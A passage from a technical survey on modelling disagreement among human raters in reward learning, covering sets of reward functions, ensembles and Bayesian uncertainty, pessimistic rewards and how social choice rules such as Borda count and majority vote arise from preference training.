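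The proof assumes that the anchor labels come from the same distribution of utilities as the comparisons. But in the experiments, a separate reward model or a language-model judge scored each answer, and fixed cut-offs turned the scores into labels. One scorer with one cut-off gives an answer the same label every time. Labels still vary among similar answers in ways the network can't fully predict, so the learned spread partly measures the difficulty of predicting the scorer. Labels from several human raters would be better evidence of disagreement, but they bring back the problem of a common scale. A strict rater and a lenient one may rank answers identically and still disagree about which ones are good, and the model would count this as spread.

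The ordinal model has a similar remedy. Some training answers are labelled good, normal or bad, and training moves the probability for each of these answers into the matching part of the rating scale. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a developer can mix these answers with ordinary pairs that have no quality labels. The labels make a rating of 7 on one prompt more comparable with a 7 on another, but a single label can't show how many raters would have chosen a different one.

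### Who the dissenters are

All the models so far draw each answer's utility independently, so they can't represent that a rater who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike another. Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones. Answers A and B are long, with A slightly better, and C and D are short, with C slightly better.

| Raters | A (long) | B (long) | C (short) | D (short) |
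|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half who like long answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Half who like short answers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose A and B are long answers, and C and D are short ones. Every rater prefers A to B and C to D, but raters split evenly between any long answer and any short one. Suppose also that a model has learned the distribution of rewards for each answer perfectly but draws each answer's reward independently. It might draw a reward of 0.2 for A from a rater who likes short answers and 0.8 for B from a rater who likes long ones, and so rank B above A. It predicts that 75% of raters prefer A to B, when all of them do, and that 75% prefer A to D, when only half do.

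No independent distributions, whatever their shape, can reproduce these shares. If A always beats B in independent draws, some number t must lie at or above every possible value of B and at or below every possible value of A. Likewise, some number u must lie at or above every possible value of D and at or below every possible value of C. B can then beat C only if t is greater than u, and D can beat A only if u is greater than t. Both have to happen half the time, which is impossible because t and u can't each be greater than the other.

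The missing correlations also matter when a system shows several answers at once. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) measures such a system by the share of users who prefer at least one of its answers to a rival's answer. If everyone values the rival's answer at 0.5, then A and C satisfy every user, while A and B satisfy only half. A model that draws each answer's reward independently predicts 75% for both pairs, so it gives no reason to offer one long answer and one short one.

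### Sets of reward functions

A model can keep these correlations by learning several complete reward functions, each of which scores every answer as one rater might. Two functions with equal weights, one for each row of the table, reproduce all six shares. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains such a set without using rater identifiers. With k reward functions r₁ to r_k and weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1, the predicted share is the total weight of the functions that prefer the first answer:

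$$\hat p = \sum_{j\,:\;r_j(x,y_1)\,>\,r_j(x,y_2)} \alpha_j$$

The set is pairwise calibrated if this equals the true share p(x,y₁,y₂) for every pair. It is calibrated to within ε if the squared difference averages at most ε over prompts and over pairs of answers from the language model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Developers also train several reward models to measure estimation error, but those models all estimate the same target, whereas these functions are meant to differ from one another.

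The predicted share uses the same formula that risk analysts use with attribute weights, except that learned reward functions replace simulated raters. Perfect pairwise calibration therefore imposes the same constraint as probabilistic inversion with pair shares as targets. Both require a distribution of consistent utility functions whose choices match the panel's. The methods differ in how they search for that distribution, how many functions they use and how they handle new items.

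### How many functions are enough

Inversion typically uses thousands of simulated raters, but a language-model developer can't train thousands of networks. Fortunately, a small set can come fairly close to the true shares. The proof imagines drawing k raters at random from the population and using their reward functions with equal weights. For a pair with true share p, the number of these raters who prefer the first answer follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error of the set's share is

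$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

This holds for each pair, so it also holds for the average over all pairs. If randomly drawn sets of k functions have an average error of at most 1/(4k), at least one set must have an error that small. About 1/(4ε) functions are therefore enough, however many raters or prompts there are. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough. An error of 5 points takes 100 functions, and an error of one point takes 2,500. The eight functions trained in the paper's experiments guarantee only that the typical error is at most about 18 points.

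The guarantee is pessimistic, since a developer can choose the functions and their weights instead of drawing them at random. For example, a single pair with a 70% share needs only two functions, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. But the proof shows only that a good set exists. Building one by sampling raters would require knowing each sampled rater's preferences over every possible answer, which is what the developer is trying to learn.

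If consistent raters produced the shares, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough to fit them perfectly on one prompt with m answers. For six answers, that is 16 functions, compared with 720 possible rankings. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that no algorithm can find these functions quickly in every large case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A quick algorithm could also be used to test whether a set of shares lies inside the linear ordering polytope. That test could then be used to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of a given list of preferences, which is known to be NP-hard.

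### Training the set

In practice, the developers add one reward function at a time. The first learns to match the observed shares. Each later function learns from the residuals, which are the observed shares minus those that the current set predicts, and the developers then adjust all the weights. For function j, the loss on a pair is

$$\Big(p - \hat p_{j-1} - \sigma\big(r_j(x,y_1)-r_j(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

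The logistic function σ stands in for an all-or-nothing vote because training needs a smooth formula.

Suppose the first function scores the majority's answer higher in every pair, and its votes count as all or nothing. If each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, the second function's loss is lowest when it gives the majority's answer a probability of p − 0.5, where p is the majority's share of the raters' votes. This probability is 20% for a 70–30 split, 40% for a 90–10 split and 50% for a unanimous vote. The second function therefore learns to score the minority's answer higher when raters disagree, most strongly where the vote was closest.

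However, the people in the minority may change from pair to pair. If 30% of raters dissent on one pair and a different 30% dissent on another, the second function will still tend to rank the minority's choice higher on both. Giving that function a weight of 0.3 then matches the share of dissenters on each pair, but wrongly implies that the same raters dissented on both. Rater identifiers would reveal the mistake, but the method doesn't use them.

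Several votes per pair make training easier, but one is enough in principle. With n votes, the expected squared error against the observed share is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

The second term is the same for every set of functions, so with enough data, the set that best predicts the votes is also the closest to the true shares. But the term can be large. With four raters and a true share of 70%, it is 0.053, equivalent to an error of 23 percentage points, so even a set that matched the true shares exactly would look poorly calibrated against the observed votes.

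### Where calibration and inversion part ways

IPF finds the solution closest to its starting sample. This criterion is somewhat arbitrary, but an analyst can state it, change it and compare the results. Pairwise calibration has no such reference point. Any set of reward functions that matches the shares satisfies it, and which set a developer gets depends on the network, the order of training and chance. For example, if raters split evenly on every pair, any reward function combined with its exact opposite is perfectly calibrated, even if one prefers answers with more commas and the other prefers answers with fewer. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that the functions resemble real raters, especially when each prompt has only two answers and even Bradley-Terry can match the shares.

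A set learned without a starting distribution might also include extreme reward functions that almost nobody would endorse. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* defines an outlier as a function that disagrees with raters' votes more than β times as often as the best possible function does, plus a margin for calibration error. It proves that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). Developers can remove them, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. The theorem helps little when raters disagree a lot. In the paper's version of MultiPref, the majority's answer gets 63% of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with at least 37% of votes. Three times 37% is 111%, so with β = 3 no function could count as an outlier.

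The neural approach's clearest advantage is generalisation, because each function can score any answer to any prompt. The paper proves that a set of functions that fits enough training pairs will fit new pairs from the same source about as well. The number of pairs needed grows slightly faster than the number of functions times the complexity of each one. But the formula's estimate is far too high to use for planning. For eight functions that each apply their own weights to the same 4,096 numbers, it requires about 39 million pairs before it guarantees anything, and MultiPref has 9,413. Experiments are needed to show whether a set trained on so few pairs generalises.

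### Densities from one person's comparisons

A related line of work also recovers a distribution from comparisons, but it is a distribution over items instead of raters. Suppose an expert has beliefs about which settings of a machine will work well. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, represent those beliefs as a probability density p(x), which is high for settings the expert considers likely. They assume that the expert's utility for x is log p(x) plus random noise. A normalizing flow, a neural network that stretches and bends a simple distribution into a complicated one, represents the density:

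$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(T^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\big|\det J_{T^{-1}}(x)\big|$$

Here T is the network's transformation, p_z is the simple density it starts from, and the last term corrects for how much T stretches or squeezes space around x. Training maximizes the probability of the expert's rankings. With few rankings, the flow tends to concentrate probability on a few points or place it in regions where the expert made no choices, so Mikkola and colleagues add a prior that favours regions around the points the expert chose.

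*Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) starts from the distribution of winners instead. If an expert compares random pairs of points, the winners cluster where the expert's density is high, but less strongly than the density itself does. Suppose the density is nine times as high in one half of the space as in the other. Under Bradley-Terry, a point from the first half beats one from the second 90% of the time. But in many pairs both points come from the same half, so winners are only 2.3 times as common in the first half as in the second.

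The paper proves that the slopes of the two log densities point in the same direction at every x and differ only by a factor τ(x). If the pairs are drawn evenly over the space and p_w is the density of winners, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \tau(x)\,\nabla \log p_w(x), \qquad \tau(x) = s\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[P(x \text{ wins})]}{\mathbb{E}[P(x \text{ wins})\,P(x \text{ loses})]}$$

The averages are over random rivals, and s is the scale of the expert's noise. The result follows from differentiating the logarithm of the average chance of winning. Moving x changes each chance of winning in proportion to that chance times the chance of losing, and dividing by the average chance of winning gives 1/τ(x) times the slope of log p. In practice, a diffusion model learns the slope for the winners, a Bradley-Terry model estimates τ, and the product of that slope and τ guides the sampling of new points from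 the expert's density.

The noise scale s has to come from outside the data, because comparisons determine only log p(x) divided by s. If the true scale is 1 and a researcher assumes 2, the recovered density is squared, so a density ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1.

Mikkola and colleagues suggest that the method could produce a reward model if the points were answers to a prompt, but they specify data from one individual. Pooling comparisons from several raters would hide their disagreement again. If half the raters favour one region by nine to one and half favour another by the same odds, the pooled votes split evenly and the recovered density is flat, as it would be for one indifferent person. Fitting a separate density for each rater would avoid this, but the researchers' tests with simulated experts used 1,000 comparisons per dimension and at most 16 dimensions. Few raters will make thousands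 of comparisons, and a reward model usually represents an answer in thousands of dimensions.

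## Telling disagreement from lack of data in a reward model

A wide spread of predicted rewards can mean that the model has seen too few comparisons or that raters want different things. More labels will shrink the spread caused by too few comparisons. If raters disagree, the developer has to decide whose preferences count, and more data can't settle that choice. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists the average rater, a subgroup, each individual user and a robust aggregate as possible targets.

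### Splitting the variance

The standard method is to train several models that each predict a mean and a variance for an answer's reward. Suppose a developer picks one of K models at random and then draws a reward from its distribution. If model k predicts mean m_k and variance s_k², and m̄ is the average of the means, the variance of that draw is

$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (m_k - \bar m)^2$$

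The average predicted variance is the spread that the models attribute to raters. The variance of the means is the spread between the models themselves, which more data should reduce. Here are two answers with the same average reward:

| | Predicted means | Predicted variances | Average variance | Variance of means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
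| Answer B | 0, 1, 2 | 0.05 each | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The models predict nearly the same mean reward for A, and all predict that raters will disagree about it, so new labels would barely change its total variance. For B, each model predicts that raters will nearly all agree, but the models predict different mean rewards. With enough labels, B's total variance should fall to about 0.05. A's 0.50 would still include rater noise as well as disagreement.

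Ordinary Bradley-Terry models don't predict a variance for the reward, but *RewardUQ* gives the same decomposition for the variance of a single vote. If model k predicts that a share p_k of raters will prefer the first response in a pair, the raters' part is the average of p_k(1 − p_k) and the models' part is the variance of p_k. Three models that all predict 50% give 0.25 for the raters' part and 0 for the models' part. Three that predict 5%, 50% and 95% have the same average prediction but give 0.115 and 0.135.

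### Models on different scales

The decomposition makes sense only if all the models use the same zero and unit, and comparisons don't determine either one. B's means of 0, 1 and 2 could come from three models that agree completely. For example, if the models give a rival answer means of −1, 0 and 1, they all score B one point higher.

*RewardUQ* addresses this with a training penalty that keeps each model's scores centred on zero, a step it describes as crucial and often overlooked. It's safer still to compute the variance of the difference between two answers' scores, because any constant added to all of a model's scores cancels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward heads trained on the same data gave the same answers scores with variances from 3 to 14. It attributes this to limited data and randomness in training, which are plausible causes, but different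 zero points could also account for some of the variance.

Models that learn their own variances can also differ in scale, by the scaling result that Fang and colleagues proved. Suppose one model predicts a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and another, with its whole scale doubled, predicts a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. Both predict the same share for every pair, but the decomposition gives a variance of 0.25 between their means. Anchor labels would put both models on the same scale.

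### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. Training several full networks takes a lot of compute, so developers often share one frozen language model and train only a small output head for each member. Others train a small set of extra weights throughout the network for each member, or use a single network and score each answer several times with random parts switched off.

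In *RewardUQ*'s version, training also pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. The heads converge where there are enough comparisons to outweigh this pull. Where comparisons are scarce, the heads stay near their different starting weights and score answers differently, so their spread can indicate missing data.

A small ensemble estimates that spread poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is about 71% for five members. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. Members that share a pretrained network and a dataset can also make the same mistake, so their agreement can be misleading.

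A Bayesian last layer needs only one model, whose reward is the usual weighted sum θᵀz of the numbers z that describe an answer. The developer starts with a normal prior on the weights and approximates their distribution after training by another normal distribution. The uncertainty u in an answer's reward is then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum p(1-p)\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

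The sum runs over the training pairs, p is the predicted share for each pair, and λ sets the strength of the prior. H grows in directions where the compared answers differed, so u is small for kinds of answers that raters have often compared.

Suppose the two answers in each of 100 pairs differ by one unit of length and nothing else, and λ is 1. If raters split evenly, H is 26 in that direction, and the uncertainty about the value of a unit of length is 0.20. If they split 90 to 10, the uncertainty is about 0.3. It stays at 1 for a feature that never varied. An even split therefore lowers this uncertainty, as it should for a measure of missing data. *RewardUQ* leaves out the p(1 − p) factor to save computation, so it gives 0.10 for both splits.

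*RewardUQ* gets confidence bounds by adding and subtracting a multiple of u. If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, each with u = 0.3, and the multiple is two, their intervals run from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.4 to 1.6. The predicted share for the better answer is 73%, with a lower bound of σ(1.4 − 1.6), or 45%, and an upper bound of σ(2.6 − 0.4), or 90%. These bounds allow for the errors in the two rewards to go in opposite directions. Both rewards depend on the same weights, so their errors often move together, and the real range is then narrower.

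No method in *RewardUQ* was consistently best. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method.

### Intervals when raters differ in reliability

Some raters are more careful than others, and a formula that ignores this can misjudge how much their votes reveal. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume a single reward function for everyone but let the noise vary with the rater's background b:

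$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(g(b)\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

The reliability g(b) depends on traits such as age, education and experience with language models. A rater with g = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a negative g tends to pick the worse answer. The algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights and updating the reliability weights. In large samples the errors become normal, so a 95% interval for a reward is

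$$\hat r(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S\,\phi}{n}}$$

where φ is the network's description of the prompt and answer, n is the number of pairs and S/n estimates the covariance of the errors in the reward weights. S/n plays the same role as H⁻¹ in the Bayesian layer, with an allowance for having to estimate reliability as well.

They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM's 1,500 participants. Two film reviews got rewards of 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the gap runs from −1.14 to 1.18, which includes zero, so the model doesn't show which review is better. Two recipes for a Bloody Mary got 1.445 and −0.101. The interval for that gap runs from 0.38 to 2.71, entirely above zero, which favours the first recipe.

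The calculation of these gaps wrongly adds the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent, on the grounds that different language models wrote the answers. The same estimated weights produce both rewards, so the errors are correlated whichever models wrote the answers. Both intervals extend 1.16 points on either side, although film reviews and cocktail recipes have little in common. Some of that width may come from features that all answers share, and that part would cancel in a correct calculation.

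The theory also assumes that the number of weights stays fixed while the number of independent pairs grows. In simulations with three reward weights, the intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. The PRISM model has 2,048 reward weights and about 17 training pairs per weight, and a typical participant supplied 28 of the pairs.

The intervals can't show rater disagreement, because the model treats every departure from the shared reward as unreliability. Raters aged 55 to 64 got a reliability coefficient 0.283 above the baseline group's, which Liu and colleagues interpret as greater rationality. A group whose tastes were closer to the shared reward would also get a higher coefficient.

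### Pessimistic rewards

Optimising a language model against uncertain scores favours answers that the reward model overrates. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A pessimistic reward counters this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the penalty by imagining an adversary. The model believes that the reward has distribution p. The adversary may substitute a worse distribution q, but pays a price β for each unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence between them:

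$$\tilde r = \min_q \big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta D(q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

Let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let q\* be the distribution p(r)e^(−r/β)/Z, which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting q\* into the definition of the divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] + \beta D(q\,\|\,p) = -\beta\log Z + \beta D(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The last term is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is −β log Z. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, Z is exp(−μ/β + v/(2β²)), and therefore

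$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{v}{2\beta}$$

The exact formula −β log Z approaches the mean reward when β is very large, and the lowest reward possible under p as β falls towards zero. For an ensemble, that lowest reward is its lowest score. Developers were already using all three rules (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) before this derivation connected them.

The variance formula can be very inaccurate when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 1, the exact pessimistic reward is 0.18 and the variance formula gives 0.28. With β = 0.1, the exact value is −0.84, but the variance formula gives −2.6, far below the lowest model prediction of −1.

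Liu and colleagues generate many answers and choose the one whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound. Their penalty is therefore a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance.

### Penalising the wrong variance

The variance in the penalty should include only estimation error. Suppose a developer mistakenly uses the total variance, which also includes rater disagreement. With β = 0.5, the penalty equals the variance. Besides answers A and B, we can include a plain answer C with a mean of 0.7, a rater variance of 0.05 and an estimation variance of 0.03.

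| | Mean | After penalty for estimation error | After penalty for total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (divisive) | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Answer B (poorly known) | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Answer C (plain) | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The correct penalty selects A, and the mistaken one selects C. More labels would eventually raise B to about 0.95 even under the mistaken penalty, but A could never get above 0.50. Training with the mistaken penalty would push the language model towards answers that nobody feels strongly about. Variance is also symmetric, so an answer that a few people love gets the same penalty as one that a few people hate.

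A developer might reasonably want to avoid answers that upset a minority. But that is a choice about whose preferences count, and developers should make it deliberately, not as a side effect of correcting for missing data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) deliberately discounts rewards for variance from both annotator disagreement and lack of data. The method assumes the reward may be further from the true objective where annotators vary more. That makes sense if annotators give noisy estimates of one true reward, but when people have different tastes, there is no single true reward to estimate. Singha tested the method with three simulated annotators in grid worlds and robot simulations.

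### Where to spend the next label

Confusing disagreement with lack of data also wastes labels. A pair with a well-measured 50–50 split looks uncertain, but another label on it teaches the model almost nothing. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, try to avoid such pairs. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers and each member of an ensemble picks the one it ranks highest. Prompts with scattered picks go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels the rest.

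The method then drops ambiguous pairs. It computes the entropy of each member's prediction p, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and drops a pair if the average exceeds 0.6. If ten members all predict 50%, the average is 0.69, so the method drops the pair. If five predict 5% and five predict 95%, the average is 0.20, so it keeps the pair.

This works only if models that have learned nothing about a pair make confident, conflicting predictions. They may all predict 50% instead, and the ensemble would then discard a pair that badly needs a label. The filter also removes pairs with well-measured 65–35 splits from the language model's training data, which removes the minority's view along with the ambiguity. Singhal and colleagues used a reward model as the labeller, so their experiments don't show how the filter handles disagreement between people.

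### What a second label adds

One label per pair isn't enough to check an ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty directly. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example about X-rays. For every scan in a large group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels are evenly mixed in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time when the scans are ambiguous and never when they are clear.

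The same check works for preferences. Two different raters vote on each pair in a group for which a reward model predicts roughly the same share. Half the rate at which they disagree estimates the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to the raters. The rest of the variance comes from differences between pairs that the model failed to predict. Asking some raters the same question again then makes it possible to separate lasting disagreement from rater noise, using the result from Saravanan and colleagues.

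Suppose the model predicts 50% for each of 1,000 pairs, so the variance of a vote is 0.25. Two different raters disagree on 30% of the pairs, and raters who see a pair twice change their answer 12% of the time.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between pairs that the model missed | 0.25 − 0.30/2 | 0.10 |
| Lasting disagreement between raters | (0.30 − 0.12)/2 | 0.09 |
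| Rater noise | 0.12/2 | 0.06 |

An ensemble that attributed all 0.25 to raters would misattribute 0.10 of it, or 40%. More labels might remove that 0.10, but only if the network can represent what distinguishes the pairs. Otherwise the developer needs a better network.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers collect repeat labels on only a subset of the dataset and use them to decide how to handle a split between raters. If many raters have no preference, the developer should ask further questions or abstain. If lasting disagreement is high, the developer should personalise. If few raters lack a preference and lasting disagreement is low, the developer should treat the split as noise.

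This takes much less data for groups of similar pairs than for single pairs. In one of the paper's simulated settings, the formula that guarantees the right action 95% of the time requires about 9,000 repeated answers for a single pair. The formula is very conservative, and in the simulations 64 repeats and 64 votes with a "no preference" option, on top of 512 ordinary votes, were enough for reliable choices. Few preference datasets have even that many votes on one pair.

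### What rater identities add

Rater identifiers help even if nobody answers the same question twice, because a rater who consistently prefers long answers will show that preference on other pairs.

Anonymous comparisons can't always rank answers by average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that this is true even with only two answers and two types of user. Information about the annotators makes the problem solvable only with further assumptions. For example, if a developer knows that one group picks A 95% of the time and another picks B 60% of the time, they still have to assume that both groups' choices are equally noisy before comparing how strongly the groups prefer their answers.

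Some ambiguity remains however many votes each pair gets. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the reward gap times the rater's attention, plus a default that favours one answer regardless of reward. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the log-odds are about 1. That fits a reward gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 2 with half attention, or no gap and a habit of picking the longer answer. All three explanations predict the same votes, so a larger network or a prior can't tell them apart. The developer has to change how raters choose, for instance by swapping the order of the answers or giving some raters more time to read.

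## Deciding with a distribution of preferences

Knowing how preferences vary across raters doesn't determine which answer a language model should give. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. A wins a vote by 60 to 40, but B has the higher mean utility, 0.66 against 0.36.

A developer can't avoid choosing between these considerations. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of training on people's preferences defines a rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose that rule.

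### Six rules for one example

| Rule | Result | Mean utility | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean utility | B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote | A | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Borda count, only A and B | A | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Highest 10th percentile | B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Mixture in proportion to the groups | A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
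| Separate models | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Choosing the highest mean treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable whoever receives it. Switching from A to B lowers the score by 0.1 for each member of the majority and raises it by 0.9 for each member of the minority. The switch is worthwhile only if 0.1 means roughly the same to both groups.

A majority vote doesn't require such an assumption. It counts only which option each person prefers, so nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how much they care, but it also doesn't account for how much the outvoted people lose.

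A Borda count gives an answer one point for every answer a rater ranks below it. With two answers, this is the same as a majority vote, but adding a third can change the result. If everyone values a third answer, C, at 0.3, the majority ranks A above B above C, and the minority ranks B above C above A. A then averages 1.2 points per rater, B 1.4 and C 0.4, so B wins instead of A.

The 10th percentile is the utility that about nine in ten raters reach or exceed. It is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Maximising it protects badly served raters without giving any single rater a veto, but it doesn't protect a group that makes up less than 10% of raters. The percentile should reflect differences between raters, not estimation error, because penalising estimation error serves a different purpose.

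Nash welfare, the product of all raters' utilities, also favours broad approval. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but the first answer has the higher product. Multiplying one rater's utilities by ten never changes which answer has the higher product, so raters' utilities don't need a common unit, though each rater's scale needs a meaningful zero.

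A proportional mixture gives every group some of what it wants, but it serves the majority worse than A alone would and the minority worse than B alone would. It makes most sense when people use the model repeatedly and value variety, as in creative writing. Separate models for the two groups work best here, if the developer can tell which group a user belongs to.

### Why a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count

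When raters disagree, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. The exact result applies to one prompt and has four conditions. The developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution, has enough votes to know every pair share, lets each answer have any score, and gets finite best-fitting scores. The Borda score of answer y is then its average share against a random rival z:

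$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y,z)\big]$$

To see why the order matches, set the derivative of the training loss with respect to y's score to zero. This gives the familiar condition that predicted wins equal actual wins:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = f(r(y)), \qquad f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(t-r(z))\big]$$

The function f is the same for every answer because all answers are compared against the same distribution of other answers. Since f also increases with t, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. If some answers are compared mostly with strong answers and others mostly with weak ones, f differs between answers, and the ranking by Borda score can differ from the ranking by reward.

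The proof above does not require the Bradley-Terry model to describe the raters correctly, although *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, lists this as an assumption. The chapter also states that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, raises the probability of answers in proportion to their Borda scores. This is a stronger result than the proof, which supports only the order.

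In the example with three answers and equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting score for B is 0.31 points above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do. Later training can magnify B's lead. In the standard setup, the ideal language model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(κr), where r is the answer's score and κ sets how strongly training optimizes the reward. With κ = 10, this multiplies the odds of B over A by about 21.

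If a developer cleans up split votes by replacing them with majority labels before training, the reward model instead ranks answers by how many rivals each one beats in a majority vote, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. A beats both B and C, so A comes first. The developer may switch the top answer from B to A without realizing they have made a decision.

When probabilistic inversion starts from a uniform sample, the mean utilities it recovers also follow the Borda count. Picking the answer with the highest recovered mean therefore gives the same result as picking the top answer from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair, so the extra work doesn't change the choice. The recovered distribution can still help with other rules, such as picking the answer with the highest 10th percentile.

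### Comparisons don't show strength of preference

The recovered means can also be badly wrong. If the panel compares only A and B, inversion from a uniform start gives A a mean of 0.53 and B a mean of 0.47, but the true means are 0.36 and 0.66. More raters wouldn't help, and neither would another starting distribution that treats the two answers alike. Any such start makes the preferences of raters who favor A as strong, on average, as those of raters who favor B, so A gets the higher mean because it wins more votes.

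The main objection to choosing by mean utility is that votes don't measure how strongly raters prefer one response to another. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and A gets 60% of the votes, A's mean utility could be anywhere from almost 0.6 above B's to almost 0.4 below it. The votes don't narrow that range, so the estimated strengths come entirely from the starting distribution and common scale that the analyst assumes.

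Attributes, or labels such as "acceptable" and "good", replace these assumptions with others that may be easier to defend. At a minimum, an analyst can repeat the calculation with several starting distributions and see whether the winner changes.

A different reply is that raters' inconsistency reveals something about strength. People who barely prefer A may pick B quite often, while people who strongly prefer B will hardly ever pick A. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with utilities u between 0 and 1:

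$$P(\text{rater picks } i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i-u_j)\big)$$

A larger β makes raters more consistent. With β = 5, a member of the majority picks A 62% of the time, and a member of the minority picks it 1% of the time. A then gets 38% of the votes. B wins for any β below about 16.

That is encouraging for ordinary comparisons, but it depends on everyone having the same β. A careless rater with strong preferences can produce the same votes as a careful rater with weak ones, so a rule based on these votes would give the careless rater less influence than a careful rater with the same preferences.

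### How much utility a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model to calculate the worst possible loss. The distortion of a rule is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable mean utility to the mean utility that the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible mean utility. In the running example, a rule that picks A achieves 0.36 instead of 0.66, a ratio of 1.8.

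Some loss is provably unavoidable when each rater makes one comparison, even with unlimited raters. In one example, β = 5 and there are many possible answers. One answer has utility 1 for 20% of raters and 0 for the rest. Every other answer has utility 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for the other 80%. The minority almost always picks its favourite, and the majority picks against it only 62% of the time. The favourite therefore gets almost exactly half the votes against every rival, and the rivals split evenly with one another. Its mean utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08, but the votes don't show which answer it is.

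The problem is that the logistic curve flattens. Raising a utility gap from 0 to 0.1 changes a vote much more than raising it from 0.9 to 1, so strong preferences get too little weight. Two straight lines bound the effect. Let L be the curve's slope at zero, which is 1/4, and ℓ its average slope between 0 and β. For any rater,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u_i-u_j)\big)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\,(L\,u_i-\ell\,u_j), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

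The right-hand side is linear, so averaging it over raters leaves only the two mean utilities. If a rule's output wins at least half the votes against the best answer, its mean utility must be at least ℓ/L times the best. The distortion is then at most

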